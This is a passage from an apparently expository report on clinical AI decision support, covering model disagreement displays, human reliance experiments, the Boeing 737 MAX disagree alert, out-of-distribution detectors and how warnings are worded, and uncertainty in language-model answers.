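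Few doctors could use "0.126 nats". The last column of the table is more useful to them. It is based on the assumptions that one of the five models has the right risk for this patient and that each is equally likely to be that model. As with the range of 5% to 25%, a doctor who must decide at once should act on the average. A doctor who could find out which model was right would intervene only if it was the fifth. By the formula used for missing tests, finding out would avoid 0.2 × (5 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.35 units of harm, more than the 0.23 units avoided by getting the lactate result.

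The estimate of her risk depends heavily on the assumption that all five models are equally credible. If the fifth model had been right in only 1 of 20 similar conflicts, a better estimate would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 55% = 7.5%.

### Why agreement can prove little

Five matching predictions amount to five separate confirmations only if the models' errors are independent. If five models each answered a yes/no question correctly for 90% of patients, and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong for only 1 patient in 100,000, and about 1 in 59,000 unanimous answers would be wrong.

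Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as a misleading entry in the record that all five read. All five are then wrong for at least 5% of patients and right for about 72.5%. A unanimous answer is wrong about 6.5% of the time, which is better than a single model's 10% error rate but far worse than the 1 in 59,000 expected if the errors were independent.

Models that share training data, inputs or design are likely to share errors. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the models use different data. Suppose that 15% of patients like the woman deteriorate, and that two models each estimate her risk at 40%, one from the X-ray alone and the other from the blood results alone. If the two kinds of evidence are independent among patients with the same outcome, her risk given both is about 72%. If both models had used the same X-ray, her risk could still be 40%,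 but the screen would show the same two estimates.

Language models complicate this further, because a developer can get several answers from one model, for example by sending it the photograph in one request and the written facts in another. The answers are then based on different data, but they reflect the same prior knowledge and the same systematic errors.

### Showing agreement between parts of a system

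Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a display of this kind. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether the asking price in 16 German listings was reasonable or too high. Three independent experts had judged each price beforehand. The researchers sent each listing to the language model GPT-5.1 three times, once with only the photographs, once with only the specifications, and once with both. All participants saw the model's advice based on both, and half also saw its separate advice based on each. Half of each group also received written explanations.

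The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right for exactly 75% of them, both when the two parts agreed and when they disagreed. The table shows how often people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice.

| | Parts hidden | Parts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Parts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Parts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Parts disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
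| Parts disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the parts agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing a conflict hardly changed their behaviour. Across all listings, showing the parts raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of 3.7 points or more.

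Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points, which was significant in the planned one-sided test, but they did not measurably improve people's ability to reject wrong advice. The group that saw both parts and explanations did best, with 66.9% correct. Accepting all the advice would have given 75%, so almost any display that made people accept more of it would have improved their results. Such a display would do harm among doctors who are better than their software.

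The experiment also cannot show whether people would respond to conflicts that predict errors, because the advice was equally accurate in listings with and without conflicts. Participants were therefore right not to react to the conflicts, although they couldn't have known this because they never learned which of their answers were correct. In many real systems, models disagree more often about difficult cases, so a conflict may be a useful warning.

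Its evidence about agreement is stronger, because people took agreement between the parts as a reason to follow the advice even though that agreement was uninformative. But the drop from 37.5% to 25.0% is based on only eight listings where the parts agreed and the advice was wrong.

### Panels of separate advisers

In a second experiment, agreement among the advisers was informative. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. The advisers were decision trees (models that reach an answer through a series of yes/no tests). Each was right about exactly 35 of the 50 cases, but they made different errors,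 which makes them a direct example of predictive multiplicity.

People were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. With three advisers instead of one, average final accuracy rose significantly on the income task, from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy rose significantly on the dating task, from about 64% to 68%. The number of advisers had no clear effect on the recidivism task, and accuracy with five advisers was not significantly higher than with one on any task.

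If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so the true figures were probably lower. Still, Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people who picked among opinions did worse than a simple average or majority vote.

They also compared unanimous panels with split ones. The table covers cases with three advisers in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

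| Task | Adopted the majority's correct answer: unanimous | Same: split 2–1 | Kept own correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Same: split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Recidivism | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous panels were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong, much as in the used-car experiment. With five advisers, a single dissenter weakened the effect. On the recidivism task, people who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer in 67% of cases when the panel was unanimous and in 38% when one adviser dissented. When the panel split 3–2, advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people became less confident on the income and recidivism tasks.

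Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views to encourage reflection. This recommendation needs some caution, because a dissenter can also give people an excuse to keep a wrong answer. On the recidivism task, people who had disagreed with a unanimous panel ended up right 67% of the time, compared with 37% when one of five advisers dissented. Part of the gap must be due to the unanimous cases being easier, since the researchers did not control when the advisers agreed.

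It also matters where the disagreement comes from. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. Each team gave its own answer first, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and finally agreed on an answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end, slightly above the 77.6% they would have achieved by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

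When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one system was right. Teams did worst when one system repeated their mistake and the other gave the correct answer. They then failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A doctor who had already decided on observation could make the same error if he noticed the four predictions of 5% and dismissed the fifth.

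Confidence scores did little to settle such conflicts. When teams revised their answers because of a system's confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time. As with the confidence fields described earlier, scores from different systems were not comparable. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. On one question, one system repeated the players' answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80%. The second system was right, and the players preferred its explanation because it referred to the wording of the question.

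Gor and colleagues also report that when teams changed an answer because the systems agreed, the new answer was always correct. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teams sometimes gave up a correct answer when both systems agreed on a wrong one. An observer identified the teams' reasons from video recordings and may have missed some of these cases. The study was also observational, so easy questions could explain part of the link between agreement and switching. The most encouraging result is that teams got better at choosing between conflicting answers as the tournament went on. Unlike the used-car participants, they learned which answer was correct after each question.

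Earlier experiments gave mixed results. According to Mishra and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found that a second opinion that contradicted an AI's advice made people rely on the advice less, whether or not it was right. In the used-car experiment, conflict did not reduce reliance, possibly because the only answers were "reasonable" and "overpriced", so whenever the two parts disagreed, one still supported the overall advice. Reingold and colleagues found that adding each model's reasons to a simple notice of disagreement could increase overreliance. Readers given a persuasive case for each side may pick the one they already favoured.

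Software companies have begun to sell tools that display answers from several models. Tsuchiya and Baba describe TeamAI, a workspace in which users send the same request to several language models and compare the answers side by side, for example when writing or programming. This view keeps the answers separate, but readers have to find the conflicts themselves and may miss one when two long answers differ in a single important sentence. The view also does not show by itself whether the models have learned from the same sources.

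### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the pilots' display is meant to show the message "AOA DISAGREE". This alert did not work on most of the aircraft Boeing delivered before the first fatal crash.

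The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's majority staff, traces the fault to a small software fix. In early 2015, the supplier of the display software delivered versions with an independent alert, as Boeing had asked. Boeing then noticed that the alert could appear even when one sensor was giving no valid reading, which would make the comparison meaningless. To prevent this, the supplier changed the software to show the alert only if a separate angle-of-attack dial was on the display. But the dial was optional, and fewer than 20% of the aircraft had it. Boeing tested the fix, found that it solved the original problem, and accepted it in July 2015 without noticing that it disabled the alert on aircraft without the dial.

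Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft, and decided to wait until 2020 to correct it. The company prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described a working alert. Pilots who saw no message therefore had reason to believe that the sensors agreed, even though the display could not have shown a disagreement.

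Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. Neither aircraft had the angle-of-attack (AOA) disagree alert, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019).

The missing alert did not set off either accident. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), lists the alert separately from the failures that pushed the aircraft down. A flight control program called MCAS read only one of the two sensors. When that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose, and did so again after the pilots tried to correct it. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS. Boeing told the committee that the alert gave only supplemental information and was not meant to prompt any particular action by the crew. In a statement that ASDNews (2019)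 republished, the company said a review board had concluded in December 2018, after the first crash, that the missing alert was not a safety problem.

The alert might have helped on the flight before the first accident. Mechanics had just installed a badly calibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. On its next flight, the data recorder showed a 21-degree difference between the sensors, more than twice the limit for the alert. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts this among three missed chances to find the faulty sensor before flight 610. An alert could have led the crew to report the problem and the mechanics to test the part, but it is uncertain whether they would have done so.

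It is also unclear how much one more alert would have helped the crew of flight 610. Indonesia's accident investigators found that several alerts and indications had already increased the crew's workload and obscured the problem. According to the FAA, Boeing's proposed correction makes MCAS compare the two sensors, adds safeguards against activating on a false reading from one of them, and makes the disagreement alert standard on every aircraft. The comparison protects the aircraft even if the pilots overlook the alert.

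### Requirements for showing disagreement

The software should first check that the models' outputs address the same question and period, and that the models' inputs are valid. It should then compare the outputs before averaging them, and keep each one in the decision record. If a conflict could trigger an automatic action, such as changing the rate of a drug pump, the software should hold back the action rather than rely on someone noticing a message.

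Mishra and colleagues propose showing the outputs of separate parts only when they conflict, so that agreement doesn't make people more compliant. For a yes/no risk, a sensible rule is to show a conflict when the outputs fall on both sides of the decision threshold and the doctor can do something to resolve it. If five outputs were all 15%, the doctor would see a single figure of 15%.

Nobody has yet tested this proposal. One weakness is that staff who learn the rule can infer that the models agree whenever the screen shows no conflict notice. That inference may persuade them less than a row of matching numbers would, but only a trial could show this. The screen also has to distinguish "no conflict" from "not compared", which the pilots' display on the 737 MAX failed to do. A hospital should test the notice on every version of the software it runs, including those without optional features.

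The notice should state what the conflict means. Mishra and colleagues suggest reporting whether disagreement has predicted errors and explaining why the parts differ, since separate arguments for each side did not help people to reject wrong advice. For the woman, the notice could read: "Four models estimate 5% and one estimates 55%, mainly because of her fast pulse. Of 40 earlier patients with a similar conflict, 6 deteriorated." The doctor then knows that the average of 15% matched the outcome in similar cases, and that he should find out why her pulse is fast. If she has just used an inhaler that speeds up the heart, he has a reason to discount the fifth prediction. If the hospital finds that conflicts do not predict errors and that its doctors cannot resolve them, it has little reason to interrupt doctors with them.

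A screen that shows agreement should also describe how independent the models are. "Five copies of one model, trained on the same patients" is a less misleading label than "5 of 5 models agree". Confidence scores from different models should appear together only if the hospital has checked all of them against outcomes in its own patients. The doctor should record an assessment before seeing the separate outputs, because the trivia teams were most likely to keep a wrong answer when one of the systems had repeated it. This step takes time, so it is best kept for cases when the models' predictions for a patient fall on both sides of the threshold.

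## Warning that a case is unlike the training data

Models that agree about a heart transplant patient may all have been trained on data that included no one like her, so the software also has to compare her with the training data. This works well for some kinds of unfamiliar case, but it misses those where the patient's record doesn't show what makes her different.

### How a case can be unfamiliar

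| What is new | Example from the emergency department | How the inputs look |
|---|---|---|
| A value outside the trained range | The patient is 1 year old, and all the training patients were adults | One value is out of range |
| A combination of values | A temperature of 40 °C with a pulse of 55, when fever nearly always came with a fast pulse | Each value is ordinary on its own |
| A device or site | A new analyser gives slightly higher lactate results | Many values shift a little |
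| A condition without a label | The model chooses among pneumonia, urinary infection and meningitis, but the patient has malaria | Often ordinary |
| The relation between inputs and outcome | A new strain of a virus makes the same symptoms more dangerous | Ordinary |

Researchers classify these changes by whether they affect how common each set of inputs is or how likely the outcome is for someone with those inputs. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in how common the inputs are while the likelihood of the outcome for given inputs stays the same. The 1-year-old is an example if age is one of the inputs. The true risk for such a child has not changed, but the model could not have learned it from its training data. In concept drift, the likelihood of the outcome for given inputs changes, as it does with the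 new strain.

*A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (2023) adds prior probability shift, a change in how common each outcome is. Suppose that 10% of the training patients deteriorated, but 20% do at a new site with sicker patients. If those who deteriorate have the same kinds of record as before, and so do those who don't, the odds for every patient rise by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old:

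(0.20/0.80)/(0.10/0.90) = 2.25.

A patient with a displayed risk of 15% has odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 0.397, which is a risk of 28%. The correct risk is above the 20% threshold for intervening and the displayed risk is below it, although nothing in her record is unusual.

Concept drift is just as hard to see in a single patient. If the new strain doubles the risk, the model still shows 15% for patients whose risk is now 30%, and the error shows only in their outcomes. Among 20 such patients, 6 deteriorations instead of the expected 3 could be chance, but among 100, 30 instead of 15 would be very hard to explain by chance. An emergency department learns these outcomes within a day, but a bank may wait years to learn that its borrowers default more often than its model predicted.

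Unfamiliar cases do not always get worse predictions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula that combined human and AI forecasts, leaving out one topic at a time, then tested it on the missing topic. On some topics the error hardly rose, and on one group of questions it was lower than that of a formula fitted to the same topic, perhaps because leaving the topic out made more training data available. This is only mildly reassuring, because the topics were new to the combining formula but not necessarily to the AI. It does mean that a detector, which measures only whether a case is unlike the training data, cannot show that the prediction is wrong.

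### Why a model can be confident about an unfamiliar case

A model's formula still produces a prediction when a case is outside the range of its training data. Suppose a logistic regression trained on adults gives a patient with a pulse of 90 a risk of 15%, and adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each extra beat per minute. At a pulse of 130 the risk is 57%, which may be about right for an adult. A crying baby can easily have a pulse of 160, and the same formula then gives a risk of 85%. The further the pulse rises above the range in the training data, the closer the predicted risk gets to 100%.

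A model that chooses among a fixed set of labels gives them probabilities that add up to 100%, even when none of the labels is right. If its only labels are pneumonia, urinary infection and meningitis, it will still divide 100% among them for a patient with malaria. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, gave photographs of faces to a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types. It classified every face as a vascular lesion, a type that involves blood vessels.

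Smaller differences can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. The skin model was right on 92% of images like its training images and on 74% of images from a related collection. The accuracy of a model that classifies lung sounds fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different stethoscope. Guessing among the four possible answers would be right about 25% of the time, so the model must have been making a systematic mistake on the new recordings.

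*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a similar failure with X-rays of children's wrists. Growing bones contain growth plates that adult bones lack, and the models wrongly classified many healthy children as having disease. The models had been trained on patients of mixed ages, so checking whether a patient's age fell within the training range would not have revealed the problem.

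### How detectors work

The simplest detector is a range check, which stores the lowest and highest training value of each input and flags a patient with any value outside these limits. This catches the 1-year-old, and the message can name the input responsible. But a single extreme training patient can stretch a range until it excludes almost nobody. Using the middle 99% of values avoids this, but with 20 unrelated inputs, about 18% of ordinary patients would fall outside at least one range (1 − 0.99²⁰). Range checks also miss the patient with a high fever and a slow pulse, since each value is common on its own.

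Distance methods can catch unusual combinations. One common version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way inputs rise and fall together:

1. The software calculates the average and the standard deviation of each input in the training data, and the correlation between each pair.
2. It expresses the new patient's inputs as standard deviations above or below their averages.
3. It combines them into one distance. For two inputs a and b with correlation r, the squared distance is (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²).
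4. It flags the patient if the distance is greater than a chosen limit, for example one that 95% of ordinary patients stay within.

Suppose temperature and pulse have a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 2.5. Another patient has the same temperature but a pulse 1.5 standard deviations below average, so her squared distance is 22.5. If both inputs follow a bell curve, 95% of ordinary patients have a squared distance below 6, so the software flags only the second patient.

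This version measures distance from an average, but a hospital treats many different groups of patients, and there may be no one near the average of them all. The alternative is to measure the distance to individual training patients. van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, illustrate this with a model that classes tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, as low or high risk. It learned from 100 patients and uses only two features of a CT scan, the tumour's roundness and a measure of its brightness. The distance between two patients is the difference in roundness plus the difference in brightness. As the text describes it, the uncertainty of a label is

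D²/a,

where D is the distance to the nearest training patient with that label and a is the distance to the nearest one without it. (The printed formula defines a slightly differently.)

Dividing by *a*, the distance to the nearest patient in the other group, can hide the fact that a patient is unlike the training data. Someone 0.5 from the nearest high-risk patient and 0.5 from the nearest low-risk one gets a "high risk" score of 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5. Someone 2 from the nearest high-risk patient and 8 from the nearest low-risk one also gets 2²/8 = 0.5, despite being far from both groups. Van Daalen and colleagues report an example of this error, in which the score accepted an outlier because it was clearly closer to one group than to the other.

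A third family of detectors uses numbers that the prediction model already produces. The model's highest probability is an unreliable warning sign, because it can be close to 100% even for an unfamiliar input such as a crying baby. Energy scores use the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the raw scores for three diagnoses are 10, 8 and 7, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities, because the conversion depends only on the differences between scores. The energy is −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃), where s₁ to s₃ are the raw scores. It is −10.2 for the first patient and −3.2 for the second, and the higher energy reflects the second patient's weaker match to every diagnosis. A related method uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features inside the model occur together. It flags a case if many of these values fall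 outside the ranges found in training.

Density models estimate how common each combination of inputs was in the training data and flag the rare ones. Counting each combination would not work, because 20 inputs with three levels each have about 3.5 billion possible combinations, and nearly all of them would have no examples. The software therefore has to learn a smooth estimate, which can be wrong where there is little data. A rare combination may also be easy to predict. For example, few patients are 97 years old with extremely low blood pressure, but a model does not need many such cases to predict that these patients are at high risk.

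### How many unfamiliar cases detectors miss

To compare detectors, researchers usually set the limit so that 95% of ordinary cases pass, then measure the share of OOD cases that also pass. That share would be 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for one that flagged cases at random. Park and colleagues report the share of OOD cases that each detector caught, so the table shows 100% minus their figures. A dash means the cases had no correct answer for the model to give.

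| Model and unfamiliar cases | Model's accuracy on them | Accepted by Mahalanobis distance | Accepted by Gram matrices | Accepted by energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: images from a related collection | 74% | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| Skin: faces | – | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Skin: everyday objects and animals | – | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Lungs: a different stethoscope | 2% | 54% | 58% | 93% |
| Lungs: sounds from YouTube | – | 2% | 3% | 92% |
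| Parkinson's: healthy people imitating patients | 27% | 2% | 1% | 30% |
| Parkinson's: everyday movements, first collection | 46% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Parkinson's: everyday movements, second collection | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices caught nearly all of the faces, objects and everyday movements, but a doctor would hardly need help to notice that a photo showed a face instead of a mole. Both methods accepted more than half of the recordings from the different stethoscope. The model was almost always wrong on recordings from that stethoscope, and a doctor would have had no obvious reason to suspect them. The failure on the related skin images is less clear, because that collection was an earlier version of the one used for training and may not have been very unfamiliar. The energy score did badly almost everywhere, although its developers got much better results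 after retraining the model to use it.

The choice of test cases therefore largely determines the headline figure. With Mahalanobis distance, the acceptance rate would be 9% for a test set of 90% faces and 10% skin images from the related collection, and 45% for an even split. The first result could be reported as "detects 91% of unfamiliar images", so a hospital that reads such a claim needs to know which images were tested.

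Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, compared two ways of recognising unfamiliar patients. They trained models on the hospital records of 21,139 intensive care patients to predict, after 48 hours, who would die in hospital. The first method measured how much the predictions of eight models differed. The second used a network designed to represent similar patients similarly and to report more uncertainty the further a new patient is from the training data. Both methods predicted deaths about equally well.

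The researchers created unfamiliar patients by altering real records in two ways. When they replaced entries with random values, the spread among models missed 1.6% of the altered patients and the distance-aware network missed 0.6%. When they replaced entries with real values from other patients, so that each value was plausible but the combination might not be, the two methods missed 34% and 22%, respectively.

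These results look worse given that Lindenmeyer and colleagues set the limit so that only 70% of ordinary patients passed, so both methods flagged 30% of them. At the usual 95%, the methods would have missed more of the altered patients. However, some of those patients had only a few changed entries, and swapping one normal pulse for another makes little difference to a record. The researchers also acknowledge that swapping can produce patients who could not exist, so the results may not carry over to real unfamiliar patients.

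A simpler experiment in the same study shows why agreement among models is a poor sign of familiarity. The training data consisted of points arranged in vertical stripes with gaps between them. Models trained on these points often agreed in the gaps, even though they had no data there. As a result, the spread among their predictions identified almost none of the new points in the gaps as unfamiliar, while the distance-aware network identified all of them.

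Software that learns which cases to pass to a person has the same weakness. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) points out that the rule for choosing those cases is also learned from training data and is less reliable on cases unlike that data. The paper proposes adding a separate detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) cases and sending every case it flags to the person. This safeguard works only when the detector flags the unfamiliar case.

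All of these detectors could easily miss the woman with the heart transplant. If the model has no input for transplants, her fever and pulse of 118 look like those of many other feverish patients. A simple rule would work better. The developers can list the groups absent from the training data, and the software can check each patient's diagnoses against that list.

A detector also cannot identify when someone is using a model for the wrong question. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after patients have completed treatment intended to cure them. People used it to choose the initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A detector might not have flagged these patients, because their ages and tumours could all have been typical of the training data.

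### How people decide on unfamiliar cases

People might compensate for a weak detector by relying less on the model when a case is unfamiliar, but experiments from 2021 had conflicting results on whether they do. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend or to identify someone's profession from a short biography. They created unfamiliar cases by leaving groups out of the training data, for example by training the model on older defendants and testing it on younger ones.

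In every task, people with AI help tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, and in predicting reoffending people occasionally did slightly better than the AI. But the gap can shrink because the AI gets worse, even if people contribute no more than before. How often people accepted wrong predictions is better evidence. In the reoffending tasks, they did so less often when the case was unfamiliar. In the profession task, people agreed with the AI more on unfamiliar cases.

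*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found a similar problem. People in that study relied on the model more outside its training distribution, where it performed worse, according to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022). This may be because cases that are unfamiliar to the model are also harder for people, who then have less confidence in their own answers. Interface designers can't assume that people will be more careful with unfamiliar cases without a warning.

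Park and colleagues tested a warning that converted the output of a detector of unfamiliar cases into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant most like the training data. They set the scale so that 95% of ordinary cases scored 90 or more. They then showed 192 online participants 24 imaginary test results for skin cancer, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease, and included the score with half of the results. High scores increased participants' trust in the results and low scores reduced it. The scores had a smaller effect, in the same direction, on whether participants would make a medical decision.

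This shows that people without medical training respond to a familiarity score, but not that they decide better with one. The results were hypothetical, and the researchers measured trust and willingness to act, not whether decisions were correct. The score will also be wrong when the detector is wrong. 54% of the recordings from the different stethoscope passed the Mahalanobis limit, so they would have scored 90 or more on a scale built from it. The model was right on only 2.1% of all the recordings from that stethoscope, so it could have been right on at most 4% of the high-scoring ones.

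Park and colleagues called their measure a "confidence score", which is also a problem because a patient can closely resemble patients in the training data and still have an uncertain outcome. A screen might show a 55% risk beside a confidence of 96, and a reader could easily mistake the 96 for the chance that the prediction is right.

*Warnings and Endorsements* measured how participants adjusted an AI's predictions. The ideal adjustment was larger for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones, but participants adjusted the two kinds by amounts that were too similar. For example, if the best adjustment is 2 points for familiar cases and 10 for unfamiliar ones, someone who adjusts every prediction by 6 is 4 points off each time. Participants who saw both kinds of case were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind.

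In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar cases reduced this error by 35% on average, an "endorsement" on familiar ones reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. The benefit persisted in a third experiment with cases only slightly outside the training range. Of the studies here, this is the best evidence that a warning about a particular case can improve decisions. But the warnings were based on the values of individual features, and it is unclear how well people would decide with a detector that misses a third of unfamiliar combinations. The experiments also took place online, and a warning might help a paediatrician less because she already knows that a pulse of 130 means something different in a baby.

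Telling people that a case is similar to the training data can also mislead them. If a new strain of a disease has changed what the symptoms mean, every patient would still look familiar and get this endorsement. People also followed wrong advice more often when they saw two parts of a system agree, and an endorsement may reassure them in the same way.

General warnings can help too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings about AI errors and biases in three experiments in a medical context and concluded that the warnings make people less likely to acquire the AI's biases. But a general warning is the same for every patient, so it can't help a doctor decide which predictions to disregard.

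### What the warning should say

Suppose an emergency department uses a model trained only on adults to assess a 15-year-old boy. The screen could show "low confidence", "outside validated population" or "no similar patients under 18 in training". All three warnings would be defensible, but they would lead the doctor to do different things.

"Low confidence" could mean that a result is missing, that models disagree or that the risk is close to 50%. The doctor might order another blood test, but it would not help because the model would process the new result as if the boy were an adult. The message could also lead the doctor to treat the 15% as a rough estimate when there may be no basis for it.

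"Outside validated population" means that nobody has checked the model's accuracy for patients like him. She then knows to rely on her own assessment, but not why he is outside the population, which could be because of his age, his postcode or the hospital's new analyser. The phrase also doesn't indicate whether the model was trained on such patients. A model may have been trained on 300 teenagers without anyone having measured its accuracy for them. Another may have been trained only on adults but proved accurate when a hospital checked it on 400 teenagers, in which case the boy doesn't need a warning.

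The message "No similar patients under 18 in training" gives the reason for the warning, so the doctor can judge the patient's pulse and blood pressure by the normal values for his age and call a paediatrician. She can also decide how much the difference matters. A 17-year-old with an adult's build is probably much closer to the training patients than a toddler is, although both would trigger the same message.

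Most of the clinicians and AI experts whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed said that doctors need to be able to compare their patient with the training population for themselves. One asked whether a model trained on patients with one stage of cancer would still suit a patient at the next stage. Another wanted to see exclusions such as pregnancy or a body mass index over 30, which are easy to forget during a busy clinic. They also asked where the data came from and how many patients it included. Several AI experts said that developers often describe a model's limitations too vaguely to be useful.

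The interviewees disagreed about how firmly the software should enforce its limits. AI experts thought it safest to block predictions outside the model's scope. Some clinicians objected, and one pointed out that some patients in their 60s function like people over 80, while some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. Age is only a proxy for how well a patient functions, which the doctor can see. The objection is weaker when a limit concerns something the doctor cannot assess by looking at the patient, such as the use of a new analyser.

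van Daalen and colleagues propose a traffic light set for each model and clinic, partly because doctors may treat a numerical threshold as a "magic cutoff". But colours have cutoffs too. Their suggestions for what to do next are more useful. For a case with high uncertainty, the doctor could get a second opinion, order a biopsy or, if the disease progresses slowly, wait and see. A biopsy helps because it examines the tumour directly. Repeating the CT scan would only give the model another picture of the same unfamiliar patient.

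Users can also help decide, before a model is put to use, which cases to trust it on. Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to find keywords that marked comments on which a moderation model could be trusted to recognise abuse. The model's reports of abuse were more accurate when it was applied only to those comments than when it was applied to all of them. A model trained on data from elsewhere also improved, but not enough to beat a list of keywords used without any model. Even with well-chosen cases, users may therefore be better off without a poorly matched model.

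### Requirements for warnings about unfamiliar cases

Developers should supply a summary of the training population with the model, listing the exclusions, the number of patients in each age group, and the sites and devices used. The software should first apply simple rules based on that summary, such as "no transplant patients" and "adults only", because warnings from these rules are easy to explain. Statistical detectors can then check for unusual combinations of values.

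The hospital should test the detectors on cases it expects to meet, such as teenagers, patients from another clinic and results from a new analyser. It should set each detector's limit so that 95% of its ordinary patients pass, then report the share of each test group that passes. It should not count pictures of faces or random numbers towards the result. It should also measure the model's accuracy on each group, since a warning is unnecessary where the model has proved reliable.

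Changes in how inputs relate to outcomes need a different check. The hospital should compare predictions with outcomes every month, and sooner after it changes a treatment, a device or the kind of patient it admits. If 30 of 100 patients with a displayed risk of 15% deteriorate, every screen should show a notice until someone has corrected the model, because no individual patient will look unusual.

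As with missing evidence, the warning should give the reason, its effect on the prediction and the next step. For the woman with the fever, it could read: "This patient has had a heart transplant, and the training data included no such patients. Do not use the 15% risk. Her pulse may be fast for reasons unrelated to infection. Call the transplant team." If a statistical detector raised the alarm and the software cannot find the reason, the screen should state this and list the inputs that contributed most to the alarm.

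A familiarity score should not be called confidence or shown as a percentage beside the risk. When the checks find nothing unusual, the screen should say only what they covered, for example "age, diagnoses and vital signs within the training data". It should not say "familiar case", because none of these detectors can establish that. A hospital that wants to add endorsements should first test them with its own doctors, including on cases where the detector is wrong.

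## Uncertainty in answers written by language models

The displays described so far start from a number, but a large language model, which generates text one token at a time, gives the doctor sentences. Suppose he suspects that the woman with the fever has pneumonia. He asks a model connected to the hospital's records whether he can give her amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. The screen shows: "She has no penicillin allergy and her kidney function is normal. Amoxicillin at the usual dose is suitable."

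An answer written by a language model has no probability attached, because the model computes probabilities only for the next token. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that the model's text can sound confident even when those probabilities reflect substantial uncertainty.

The answer also contains three claims, which may not be equally well supported. If the first two are each 99% likely to be right and the third 60%, the average is 86%, but the chance that all three are right is 59% (assuming independent errors). Neither figure shows the doctor which claim to check. Most existing methods produce one confidence value for a whole response. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) objects to this on similar grounds and trains a model to express its uncertainty about each claim.

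### Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers

The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If a sentence has ten tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact wording is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. "She isn't allergic to penicillin" and "She has no penicillin allergy" make the same claim, but each has its own probability, so a low figure may only mean that the claim can be worded in many ways. High token probabilities can mislead too. Once a model has written the wrong drug name, it may give the dose that follows a probability close to 1, because the dose is right for that drug.

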